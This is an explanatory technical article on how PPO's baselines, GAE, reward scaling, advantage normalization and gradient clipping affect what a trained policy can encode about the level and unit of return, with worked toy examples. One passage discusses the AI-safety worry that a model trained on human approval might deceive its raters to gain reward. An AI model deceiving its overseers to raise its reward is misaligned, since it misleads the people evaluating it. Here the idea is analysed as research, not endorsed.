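# What PPO's baselines and advantage normalization leave the policy to learn about return

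## Return, advantage and what it would mean for a policy to encode return

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, a reward function scores what happened, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is one of the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms. Researchers at OpenAI published it in 2017 and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games, and developers have since applied it to language models.

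PPO trains on an estimate of how much better an action turned out than the average action in the same situation, rather than directly on reward. Implementations usually shift and rescale these estimates again within each batch of data. These steps seem to remove information about how much reward was available and how large one point of reward is. Whether the trained network can still encode either depends on the setup, and people who argue about what AI systems "want" have drawn opposite conclusions from the same algorithm.

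### The vocabulary, in one small game

In a hypothetical two-move game, the player starts in a hall with a north door and a south door. Each door leads to a room with a red lever and a blue lever, and pulling a lever ends the game. Walking through a door earns no points. In the north room, the red lever earns 10 points and the blue lever earns 8. In the south room, the red lever earns 2 points and the blue lever earns none.

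The hall and the two rooms are the *states* of this game, the doors and levers are the *actions*, and the points are the *reward*. One run from hall to lever is an *episode*. The *return* from some point in an episode is the sum of the rewards from there to the end. In longer games, a discount factor slightly below 1 usually shrinks later rewards. A *policy* assigns probabilities to the actions in each state. In PPO the policy is a neural network, the *actor*, which outputs one unnormalized score (a *logit*) per action. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. When the actor is a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the reward is often a single score for the finished answer.

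OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of its introduction to reinforcement learning, defines the remaining quantities. The *value* of a state is the expected return for a player who starts there and follows a given policy. The *action-value* is the expected return for a player who first takes one particular action there and follows the policy afterwards. The *advantage* of an action is its action-value minus the value of the state. For a player who flips a fair coin at every choice, the game gives these numbers:

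| State | Action | Action-value | Value of the state | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | north door | 9 | 5 | +4 |
| Hall | south door | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| North room | red lever | 10 | 9 | +1 |
| North room | blue lever | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| South room | red lever | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| South room | blue lever | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The north room has nine times the value of the south room, but the levers have the same advantages in both. OpenAI describes the advantage as suited to cases where we only need to know how an action compares with the others on average, not how good it is "in an absolute sense".

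Advantages also depend on the policy. Once the player always pulls red, the north room is worth 10, so the red lever's advantage there falls to 0 and the blue lever's falls to −2. Every move a perfectly trained player makes has an advantage of 0, whatever the room is worth.

The learner isn't given this table, so a second network, the *critic*, learns to predict the return from each state. Its training targets are the returns that the player collects. The critic's output is therefore in points, and under the coin-flipping policy it should approach 9 in the north room and 1 in the south room.

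### The policy gradient and the choice of weight

PPO belongs to the family of policy gradient methods, which adjust the actor's parameters in the direction that raises expected return. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, write the direction in a general form:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

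Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that an actor with parameters $\theta$ gives to action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction of parameter change that raises the log of that probability fastest. For each recorded action, the update pushes the log-probability up if the weight $\Psi_t$ is positive and down if it is negative, in proportion to the weight's size. The update gets information about reward only through $\Psi_t$.

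The weight in the formula can take different forms, and the paper lists six: the total reward of the episode, the reward that followed the action, that reward minus a baseline, the action-value, the advantage, and the critic-style one-step error (the reward just received plus the value of the next state, minus the value of the present one). A *baseline* is any quantity that does not depend on the action taken, usually the value of the state.

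Suppose the coin-flipping player goes north and pulls the blue lever, for a return of 8. If the weight is total reward, both actions get +8, even though blue is the worse lever. Episodes in which the player pulls the red lever return 10 and push harder the other way, so learning still goes in the right direction on average, but noisily. If the weight is the advantage, going north gets +4 and pulling the blue lever gets −1. Schulman and colleagues argue for using the advantage because a gradient step should make better-than-average actions more probable and worse-than-average ones less so, and they note that this choice yields almost the lowest possible variance. However, the learner has to estimate the advantage, which is why it needs a critic.

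PPO keeps this scheme and limits how far one batch of play can move the actor. A plain policy gradient method uses each batch for a single update and then needs fresh data. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, reported that repeated updates on the same batch often changed the policy by destructively large amounts. Their remedy takes, for each recorded action, the ratio $r_t(\theta)$ of its probability under the current actor to its probability under the actor that collected the data, and clips that ratio to a band around 1. Split by the sign of the advantage, the objective is:

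$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t[\ell_t], \qquad \ell_t = \begin{cases} \hat{A}_t \cdot \min\{r_t(\theta),\, 1+\epsilon\} & \text{if } \hat{A}_t \ge 0 \\ \hat{A}_t \cdot \max\{r_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon\} & \text{if } \hat{A}_t < 0 \end{cases}$$

The hat on $\hat{A}_t$ marks an estimated advantage, and a typical $\epsilon$ is 0.2. The red lever in the north room has a starting probability of 0.5 and an advantage of +1. Its term grows until training has raised the probability to 0.6, a ratio of 1.2, and then goes flat, so this sample stops raising the probability. The blue lever's term goes flat once its probability has fallen to 0.4. If other samples lower the red lever's probability below 0.5, the minimum in the formula keeps the slope in place, so this sample still works to raise it. In a comparison on seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best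 result 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the same objective without clipping averaged −0.39. A ten times larger advantage makes the slope ten times steeper, but the term goes flat at the same probability, because the clipping range applies to the probability ratio and isn't measured in units of return.

*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes an alternative to this recipe but still describes PPO as using the same clipped objective and a learned value function. Generalized advantage estimation then computes each advantage as a weighted sum of the value function's one-step errors.

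### Level and unit, and three places to look for them

Asking whether a policy encodes return can mean asking about the *level* of return or about its *unit*. The level is how much return to expect from a state, as distinct from how the available actions compare. The north room has a level of 9 and the south room a level of 1. The unit is the scale of reward, which determines whether the gap between two levers is 2 points or 20. The level and the unit can vary separately. Adding 100 points to every lever's reward raises all the levels by 100 and changes no advantage, while multiplying every reward by ten makes both the levels and the advantages ten times as large.

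The level of return in one state can still affect the advantages in the state before it. The lever updates in the two rooms don't depend on the difference between 9 and 1, but that difference produces the advantages of +4 and −4 in the hall. An actor trained on perfect advantages therefore still receives evidence that north is better than south. No advantage in this game reflects the 100 points added to every ending.

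Level or unit could show up in the actor's *action probabilities*. If the trained actor pulls the red lever nine times in ten in both rooms, its outputs there are identical, and you can't tell from them which room is richer. The unit is harder to rule out. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so if training tied that difference in some fixed way to the gap in points, an observer could calculate the gap from the probabilities. Whether PPO creates such a tie depends partly on the entropy bonus, an optional term that rewards the actor for keeping its choices random.

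The *hidden activations*, the numbers that the network computes between input and output, could carry information that never reaches the output. Two rooms with identical lever probabilities may still produce quite different activations, and a researcher could fit a small predictor of the room's value, 9 or 1, from those activations. Accurate predictions would be hard to interpret, because the activations may only encode which room the player is in, and in this game the room determines the value.

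The third place is *behaviour in new situations*. Suppose both rooms have an extra lever under a sign that promises exactly 5 points, and the player can read. To refuse the offer in the north room and accept it in the south room, the player needs the level of return in each room, in the same points as the sign. A preference for red over blue is not enough. If the designer had multiplied the original payments by ten, refusing would be right in both rooms, but nothing in training would have required either answer.

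New situations can also reveal differences between policies that behaved the same way in training. *Models Don’t “Get Reward”*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment that Langosco and colleagues ran in the video game CoinRun. The agent earned reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand side of the level during training, so its behavior fitted "go to the coin" and "go right" equally well. When the experimenters moved the coin to the left, the agent kept running to the right.

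These distinctions matter because some claims about trained systems depend on whether the policy encodes return. A common worry in AI safety is that, because people reward a model for answers they approve of and people can be deceived, the model will exploit this to get more reward and so become deceptive. Taken literally, a model that does this ranks its options by the reward it expects from them, which would require something that functions as an estimate of return. Finding such an estimate in the actor would confirm one thing the argument requires, but it wouldn't be enough, since the actor could contain an accurate estimate that has no influence on its actions.

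The absence of a level or a unit would not refute the story either. The best play in the two-room game stays the same if every lever gives 100 more points or ten times as many, so a player can maximize return with no record of either change. Level and unit matter when the player must weigh the game against something outside it, as with the lever under the sign.

### "The policy never sees the return" and "the critic passes it on"

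*Models Don't "Get Reward"* states the first intuition plainly. The model takes actions over many episodes, a separate reward function grades them, and gradient descent changes the parameters to make the good actions more likely. The model never receives reward as an input. The essay compares this to breeding the dogs that sit on command, rather than giving a dog a biscuit for sitting, and concludes that reward selects parameters. Adding a critic doesn't change this, because its predictions are used to calculate the weight on each action's gradient and are never given to the actor as input.

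This correctly describes what happens while the actor plays in the standard setup, but it is weaker as an account of what the parameters can hold. Every update depends on reward, and a long series of updates can leave information in the network that was in no single input. For example, the trained actor prefers the north door because going north led to more reward, even though nothing in the hall displays the number 9.

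The critic has to learn the level of return, in points, and in many implementations the actor and the critic are two outputs of one network. For such shared networks, "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" gives a combined objective that adds the critic's squared prediction error to the clipped policy objective as a penalty. Reducing that error changes the layers the actor also uses, so information about the level of return can enter them directly. With separate networks, as in the paper's 2017 robot experiments, the only training signal the actor receives is the weight on each action, from which the critic's prediction has already been subtracted. Sharing a network therefore matters far more for what the hidden activations encode than for the action probabilities.

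Reward can also reach a policy through its input. One reply in *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question thread on the same forum, illustrates this with a choice between two levers, one with a reward of 1 and the other 0. A simple network with no input, trained by policy gradient, learns to pull the left lever. If the rewards then swap, it keeps pulling left, and even renewed training takes a long time to undo the habit. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, gets the same training but also receives the history of its rewards. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, and then switches with its parameters frozen. The example illustrates a pattern familiar from meta-learning research, and its logical point doesn't depend on the exact number of pulls. The absence of a model of reward in a training algorithm does not imply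 that the networks it produces contain none. This remains true when every update is weighted by a pure advantage, because the recurrent network receives its rewards through its input.

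## Following a reward through PPO to the policy update

In ordinary PPO code, a reward passes through about ten operations before it changes the actor, and several of them alter or discard its units. The 2017 paper describes only some of these operations. The fullest account of the rest is the ICLR Blog Track post *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*, which traces the revision history of OpenAI's PPO code, takes the January 2020 version as the official one, and reproduces its results. Two other implementations stay close to that version. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo* is part of a general-purpose library, and CleanRL's *ppo_continuous_action.py* is a single 332-line file for robot-control tasks.

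We can trace the effect of each operation on a batch of two three-step episodes. The rewards are 0, 0 and 1 in episode A and 0, 0 and 0 in episode B. The critic predicts 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 at the three steps of both episodes, and the discount factor is 1.

### Clipping and scaling the reward

Developers often change the reward before PPO receives it, using a wrapper, a layer of code between the environment and the learner. For Atari games, the official code replaces every reward with its sign, so any gain counts as +1 and any loss as −1. An earlier Atari system introduced this rule so that one learning rate could work across games with very different scores. Its designers acknowledged, in a passage quoted by ICLR Blog Track, that the agent can then no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

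Sign clipping would change the two-room game itself. Both levers in the north room would give a reward of +1, as would the red lever in the south room. Red would no longer be better than blue in the north, and the coin-flipping player's advantage for going north would shrink from +4 to +0.25. Two other Atari wrappers also change the return. One repeats each action for four frames and sums the rewards before clipping, and the other ends the episode whenever the player loses a life. An Atari critic therefore learns to predict the discounted sum of +1s and −1s up to the next lost life, rather than the score on the screen.

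For simulated robots the official code uses reward scaling. The wrapper keeps a rolling sum $R_t$ of past rewards, tracks the variance of that sum over training, and divides each new reward by the standard deviation:

$$R_t = \gamma R_{t-1} + r_t, \qquad r_t^{\text{scaled}} = \frac{r_t}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R) + 10^{-8}}}$$

Reward scaling doesn't subtract a mean, so a positive reward stays positive. Suppose the statistics come from only the six steps of the example, and the sum restarts in each episode. The sums are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their standard deviation is 0.37, so the final reward of episode A becomes 2.68. If that reward were 100 instead of 1, the standard deviation would be 37 and the scaled reward would still be 2.68. A critic trained on scaled rewards therefore gets the same reward in both cases.

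According to Gymnasium's *Reward Wrappers*, the documentation for the environment library that CleanRL uses, the aim is to give the moving average of rewards a fixed variance. The divisor changes as the policy improves and collects different rewards, so the same event can produce a scaled reward of 3 early in training and 1 later. Both the official code and CleanRL then clip the scaled reward to the range from −10 to 10, which can shrink rare rewards. If one step in 400 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0, that reward scales to about 20 and clipping reduces it to 10.

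The PPO class in Stable-Baselines3 does not scale rewards, so its critic learns in the environment's own units unless the user adds a wrapper. The worked batch also keeps its original rewards, to isolate the effect of the later operations.

### From critic predictions to advantages

The critic's predictions are in the units of whatever rewards reach it. They enter the advantages through the one-step error:

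$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The value after an episode's last step counts as 0. In episode A the errors are 0 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, then 0 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, then 1 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.2. Episode B has the same first two errors, and its last error is 0 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.8.

With a perfect critic, each one-step error is an unbiased estimate of the advantage. With an imperfect critic, it contains the critic's mistake about the next state. In their 2015 paper, Schulman and colleagues reduce this dependence by looking further ahead. Their $k$-step estimate adds up $k$ discounted rewards, uses the critic only for the state after that, and subtracts the prediction for the present state:

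$$\hat{A}_t^{(k)} = \left(\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \gamma^j r_{t+j}\right) + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

For the first step of episode A, the one-step estimate is 0.1 and the two-step estimate is 0.3. The three-step estimate is 0.5, the return of 1 minus the 0.5 that the critic predicted. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) averages all of these, and its second parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink. Every $k$-step estimate is itself a discounted sum of one-step errors, so the average simplifies:

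$$\hat{A}_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k \ge 1} \lambda^{k-1} \hat{A}_t^{(k)} = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Here $\lambda$ is 0.5, so the one-step estimate gets a weight of one half and the two-step estimate one quarter. The remaining quarter goes to the estimates of three steps and more, which are all equal because the episode has ended by then. For the first step of episode A, the weighted sum is 0.05 + 0.075 + 0.125 = 0.25. Code computes the same number by looping backward through the episode with the recursion $\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\hat{A}_{t+1}$. From the last step to the first, episode A's values are 0.2, then 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25. Episode B's are −0.8, then 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, then 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.

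The first action in episode B gets an advantage of 0 because the critic's predictions rose over the next two states and the failure at the end offset that rise. With $\lambda = 0$ the same action would get +0.1, and with $\lambda = 1$ it would get −0.5.

Both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ trade bias against noise. At $\lambda = 1$ the estimate is the observed discounted return minus the critic's prediction. A bad critic then adds no bias to the policy gradient, but the estimate includes the randomness of every later reward. A lower $\lambda$ reduces this noise and adds bias only to the extent that the critic is wrong. Setting $\gamma$ below 1 adds bias even with a perfect critic, because it gives less weight to an action's delayed effects. The scale of the critic's output also depends on $\gamma$, as well as on the reward. An agent that earns 1 point at every step, indefinitely, has a value of 100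 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 200 at $\gamma = 0.995$.

Schulman and colleagues tested $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ with TRPO, PPO's more complicated predecessor. When balancing a pole on a cart, averaged over 21 runs, the best results came with $\gamma$ between 0.96 and 0.99 and $\lambda$ between 0.92 and 0.99. For a simulated two-legged robot, over nine runs, the best results came with $\gamma$ between 0.99 and 0.995 and $\lambda$ between 0.96 and 0.99. They found the bias at $\lambda = 0$ prohibitively large. PPO code almost always uses $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. Their product is about 0.94, so errors more than about 17 steps ahead contribute little to an action's advantage.

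The 2015 paper also describes the GAE formula as a change to the game's rewards. In the modified game, the player receives the one-step error at every step instead of the original reward. If the critic is perfect, the modified game has the same advantages as the original, and every state has a value of 0. In the two-room game, the north door would give +4 and the south door −4, while red levers would give +1 and blue levers −1 in both rooms. The coin-flipping player would have an expected return of 0 from either room, although one was worth 9 and the other 1 in the original game. GAE is the sum of these modified rewards, discounted by $\gamma\lambda$ instead of $\gamma$.

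PPO collects data in segments of fixed length, which often stop in the middle of an episode. The code then uses the critic's prediction for the next state in place of the rewards that haven't arrived yet. Many environments also cut an episode off after a set number of steps, and both the official code and CleanRL treat this cut as a real ending with a next value of 0. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step, and its critic predicts 100 because it can't tell from the state how much time is left. At the cut-off, the one-step error is 1 + 0 − 100 = −99, where an uninterrupted run would give about 0. The recursion passes a shrinking share of this penalty to the preceding actions, so the actor's weights depend on the level of return for reasons unrelated to the quality of the actions. ICLR Blog Track notes that the code should use the critic's estimate here, but its reproduction keeps the flaw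 to stay faithful to the official code.

The same computation supplies the critic's training targets. The official code and CleanRL set each target to the advantage plus the old prediction, which in the example gives 0.75, 0.9 and 1 for episode A and 0.5, 0.4 and 0 for episode B. *Source code for spinup.algos.pytorch.ppo.ppo*, from OpenAI's teaching library Spinning Up, instead uses the observed rewards from each step onward, which would be 1, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 0. Schulman and colleagues tried both kinds of target in 2015 and noticed no difference in performance. Both kinds are in points, and the code never normalizes them by the batch's mean and standard deviation.

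### Normalizing the advantages

Before the advantages weight the policy update, the code subtracts their mean $\mu$ and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat{A}_i^{\text{norm}} = \frac{\hat{A}_i - \mu}{\sigma + 10^{-8}}$$

The small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The algorithm in the 2017 paper computes the loss directly from the advantages, without normalizing them, and an ICLR Blog Track post classes normalization as a code-level optimization rather than part of the theory. Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL both normalize advantages by default.

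The six advantages have a mean of −0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.38. The last two columns repeat the calculation with every reward and every critic prediction multiplied by 100.

| Step | Reward | Critic | One-step error | Advantage | Normalized | Advantage, ×100 | Normalized, ×100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 25 | 0.77 |
| A2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 30 | 0.90 |
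| A3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 20 | 0.64 |
| B1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| B2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.42 | −20 | −0.42 |
| B3 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.80 | −2.00 | −80 | −2.00 |

The action at B1 had an advantage of 0, and now it gets a positive push of 0.11, because actions in this batch did slightly worse on average than the critic predicted. A positive push doesn't always make an action more likely. If the actions at A1 and B1 were different choices in the same state, each with a probability of one half, A1's push of 0.77 would outweigh B1's push of 0.11, and the action at B1 would become less likely.

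If the critic's predictions grow along with the rewards, multiplying the rewards by 100 multiplies the mean and standard deviation of the advantages by 100 too, so the normalized column doesn't change. If the designer raised the reward to 100 in the middle of training and the critic still predicted 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the advantages would be 25, 49.8 and 99.2 in episode A and would stay at 0, −0.2 and −0.8 in episode B. They would normalize to −0.11, 0.58 and 1.93 for episode A and to about −0.8 for each step of episode B. Because the first action of the successful episode would have a negative normalized advantage, the update would push its probability down. A change of unit therefore affects the actor until the critic catches up.

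The table uses the population standard deviation, which divides the summed squares by the number of samples $N$. PyTorch, the neural network library that Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL use, divides by $N - 1$ by default. This makes the normalized values about 9% smaller with six samples, so B3 would be −1.83, but less than 1% smaller with the usual 64. PyTorch's default is undefined for a single sample, and Stable-Baselines3 skips the normalization in that case.

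Batches in real training contain thousands of steps, which the code shuffles and divides into minibatches. The official code, Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL all normalize within each minibatch, so an action's weight depends on which other actions are in its minibatch. Suppose the six steps were split into two minibatches of three, with all of episode A in one. Its advantages of 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 would become 0, 1.22 and −1.22, and the action that earned the only reward would get the most negative weight in its minibatch. The mean and standard deviation vary much less in a minibatch of 64. OpenAI's Spinning Up code normalizes once over all the data it has collected, so each action's weight stays the same throughout the update. ProtoMotions, NVIDIA's library for training simulated characters, can use moving averages of the mean and standard deviation across updates.

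### The three parts of the loss

The clipped objective combines each normalized advantage with the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. Every ratio is 1 in the first minibatch of an update, because the actor hasn't changed yet. The normalized advantages average 0, so the clipped loss starts at 0. Its gradient is still the sum from the policy gradient formula, weighted by the normalized advantages in the table.

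The action at B3 has a weight of −2.00, so the update pushes its probability down about 18 times as hard as it pushes up the probability of the action at B1. With a clipping range of 0.2, each push stops once the probability has changed by 20%, but the probability can still end up past that limit. Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, point out that a sample whose ratio has jumped past the limit has no gradient left to bring it back. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they found that standard PPO kept exceeding the limit with ten passes over each batch but stayed within it with one.

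The code adds an entropy bonus and a value loss to the clipped loss. Entropy is in logarithmic units, and multiplying all rewards by 100 doesn't change it. The entropy coefficient is 0.01 in the official Atari settings and 0 in the official robot settings, in Stable-Baselines3 and in the CleanRL file. The value loss is the critic's squared error against its targets, multiplied by 0.5. CleanRL also halves the squared error, so its effective coefficient is 0.25.

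Because the official code and CleanRL define the critic's target as advantage plus old prediction, the critic's error at the start of an update is the advantage before normalization. In the worked batch, the mean squared error is 0.145. Multiplying rewards and predictions by 100 raises it to 1,454 but leaves the clipped loss and the entropy unchanged. A GitHub user asked CleanRL's developers about this mismatch, citing an environment that gives rewards between 0 and 1,000 per step, and suggested normalizing the value loss as well. CleanRL's robot-control file reduces the mismatch by scaling rewards before the critic receives them. Without this scaling, a larger reward unit gives the value loss far more influence over any layers the actor and critic share.

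The official code and CleanRL also clip the value loss. Once a prediction has moved toward its target by more than the clipping range, its gradient is zero. The range is the same $\epsilon$ used for the probability ratio, but here it is in units of return. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, a critic that predicts 0.8 when the target is 1 can close the gap in one update. If rewards and predictions are 100 times larger and $\epsilon$ is unchanged, the critic has to move from 80 to 100, which takes about a hundred updates. Stable-Baselines3 leaves this clipping off by default, and its documentation warns that it depends on the reward scaling.

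### Gradient clipping and the optimizer

Every minibatch produces one gradient step for the actor and the critic together. As Wang and colleagues note, the number of gradient steps per update is the number of passes over the data times the number of minibatches. The usual robot settings, with 2,048 steps of data, minibatches of 64 and ten passes, give 320 gradient steps, while the official Atari settings give 16. The code computes the advantages before the first gradient step and then holds them fixed. This order matters because, as Schulman and colleagues explained in 2015, if the critic had already fitted the new data perfectly, every one-step error would be 0 and the actor would learn nothing.

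Before each step, the code computes the norm of the gradient, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the norm exceeds 0.5, the code scales the whole gradient down to a norm of 0.5. Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL clip the actor's and critic's parameters in a single call, so a large critic error shrinks the actor's gradient even when the two networks are separate.

In a hypothetical minibatch, the actor's gradient has a norm of 0.3 and the critic's 0.4, so the joint norm is 0.5 and clipping at 0.5 changes nothing. If a hundredfold larger reward unit raises the critic's norm to 40, clipping divides both gradients by 80, and the actor's norm drops from 0.3 to less than 0.004, even though the normalized advantages are identical in the two cases.

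Most of this difference disappears in Adam, the optimizer that converts gradients into parameter changes. Adam keeps a running average $\hat{m}$ of each parameter's gradient and a running average $\hat{v}$ of its square, and with a learning rate $\eta$ it changes the parameter by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\, \frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}} + \epsilon_{\text{Adam}}}$$

If the gradient is consistently 80 times smaller, the numerator and the square root in Adam's update shrink by the same factor, so the step stays nearly the same size. The official code and CleanRL set $\epsilon_{\text{Adam}}$ to $10^{-5}$, a thousand times PyTorch's default, which makes small gradients produce somewhat smaller steps. If the hypothetical actor has 5,000 parameters, the clipped gradient averages about $5 \times 10^{-5}$ per parameter, and the constant makes its steps about 16% smaller. The clipping factor also varies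 between minibatches, so a minibatch counts for less in the actor's running average when the critic is far off than when it is accurate. With joint gradient clipping, the unit of reward can still indirectly affect how the actor learns, though the effect is probably small when the rewards are already scaled.

### Default settings

| Setting | Official code, Atari | Official code, robots | Stable-Baselines3 | CleanRL, robots |
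|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward treatment | sign only | scaled, clipped to ±10 | none in the PPO class | scaled, clipped to ±10 |
| $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ | 0.99, 0.95 | 0.99, 0.95 | 0.99, 0.95 | 0.99, 0.95 |
| Advantage normalization | per minibatch | per minibatch | per minibatch | per minibatch |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Clipping range $\epsilon$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
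| Value-loss clipping | on | on | off | on |
| Entropy coefficient | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient-norm limit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Learning rate | 0.00025, falling to 0 | 0.0003, falling to 0 | 0.0003, constant | 0.0003, falling to 0 |
| Actor and critic | shared layers | separate | depends on the policy class | separate |

The official Atari settings combine shared layers with an active entropy bonus, and the official robot settings have neither. Atari and robot policies trained using "PPO with default settings" can therefore differ in what they encode about return, so an experiment on one is weak evidence about the other.

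## Finding which features of reward the update ignores

Suppose a designer changes the reward function and reruns PPO with the same random numbers. If every gradient that reaches the actor stays the same, the two trained actors are identical, and testing them can't reveal which reward function produced which. We can find what the update ignores by looking for reward changes of this kind. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) states the general rule that if two reward functions produce the same object, they also produce the same result for anything computed from it. So if an actor learns about reward only from normalized advantages, two reward functions that give the same normalized advantages have the same effect on it.

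### Raising every reward in one state

A baseline that depends only on the state adds nothing to the gradient on average. For any such baseline $b(s)$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = b(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)} = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

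The action probabilities in a state sum to 1, so the actor can raise one only by lowering others. An equal weight on every action therefore cancels out. Williams proved a version of this in 1992 for REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm, and Sutton and colleagues made it part of their policy gradient theorem in 2000.

For example, suppose a rich state has a red lever worth 10 points and a blue lever worth 9, while a poor state has levers worth 1 and 0. In both states, the player flips a coin to choose a lever. One parameter in each state (the red logit minus the blue logit) controls the choice. Pulling red raises this parameter by half the weight on the action, and pulling blue lowers it by half the weight.

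| State and weight | Push after red | Push after blue | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, raw return | +5 | −4.5 | +0.25 |
| Rich, return minus 9.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Poor, raw return | +0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Poor, return minus 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The average push is +0.25 in all four rows. It equals the gap between the levers' returns, which is 1 point in both states, times the product of the levers' probabilities. The exact gradient doesn't depend on how high a state's returns are overall, so the baseline isn't what removes that information. This matters for the argument that PPO hides return from the policy by training on advantages, because plain REINFORCE with raw returns would produce the same preferences on average. The baseline does remove noise. With raw returns, a single pull in the rich state pushes the parameter up or down by about 5, depending on which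 lever the policy samples.

In *Relative Value Learning*, Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling (2026) tested whether PPO can do without the level. They replaced the critic with a network that takes two states and outputs only the difference between their values. Swapping the states always flips the sign of the output, so the network cannot express an absolute value. PPO with this critic scored higher than standard PPO on 30 of 49 Atari games, with ten runs per game. Results varied a lot between games. PPO with the new critic averaged about 139,000 points on Video Pinball against standard PPO's 37,000, but 1,226 on Centipede against 4,386. This is good evidence that PPO can learn without an absolute critic, and weaker evidence that it learns better that way.

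The new critic still needed some information about how episodes compare. If every episode's first state was given a value of 0, a constant related to that state's true value remained in the episode's advantages. This constant averages out by the baseline identity, but it adds noise that grows with its square. Höftmann and colleagues therefore estimated how the starting states in each batch compare with one another, and most games needed this correction.

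The identity covers only constants that apply to every action in a state, so a difference in reward level between the rooms of the two-room game still affects the update in the hall. If the designer adds 100 points to both levers in the north room only, the lever updates there stay the same, but the coin-flipping player's advantage for taking the north door rises from +4 to +54.

### Multiplying every reward

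Advantages keep the unit of reward, and normalization removes it. If every advantage in a batch changes from $\hat{A}_i$ to $c\hat{A}_i + d$ with $c > 0$, the mean becomes $c\mu + d$ and the standard deviation becomes $c\sigma$, so

$$\frac{(c\hat{A}_i + d) - (c\mu + d)}{c\sigma} = \frac{\hat{A}_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The small constant in the denominator breaks this equality only if the advantages are about as small as $10^{-8}$. Here $d$ is added to the advantages. A constant added to the rewards can have a different effect, because it passes through the returns and the critic first.

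Normalization divides every advantage in the batch by the same standard deviation, so it keeps the ratios between gaps. Suppose the levers in state X are 100 points apart and the levers in state Y are 1 point apart. The coin-flipping player's advantages are ±50 and ±0.5. If the batch contains both states equally often, the standard deviation is about 35.4, and the normalized advantages are ±1.41 and ±0.014. X still gets a push 100 times as large as Y's. Multiplying all rewards by ten doesn't change the normalized advantages, but multiplying only X's rewards by ten cuts Y's to ±0.0014. In a batch containing only Y, they would be ±1. The actor therefore receives information about how a gap compares with others in the same batch, but not about whether it is 1 point or 100.

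In very small batches, even the ratios disappear. Cho and Han (2026) prove in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* that normalizing two unequal values with the population standard deviation gives +1 and −1, however far apart they are. They studied evolution strategies, which compare random changes to a model's parameters instead of using policy gradients, but the arithmetic is the same. They also note that updates based on raw values shrink as the differences in reward shrink, while normalized updates do not.

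Even without normalization, the Adam optimizer cancels most of the effect of the reward's unit, just as it cancels most of the shrinking from gradient clipping. Multiplying every gradient by the same factor from the first step onward doesn't change Adam's steps, unless the gradients are so small that the constant $\epsilon_{\text{Adam}}$ matters. For the hypothetical actor above, with 5,000 parameters and a gradient norm of 0.3, a typical gradient entry is about 0.004. With the usual PPO constant of $10^{-5}$, making the rewards 100 times smaller shortens Adam's steps by about 19%, and making them 1,000 times smaller shortens them by about 70%. Making the rewards larger has almost no effect.

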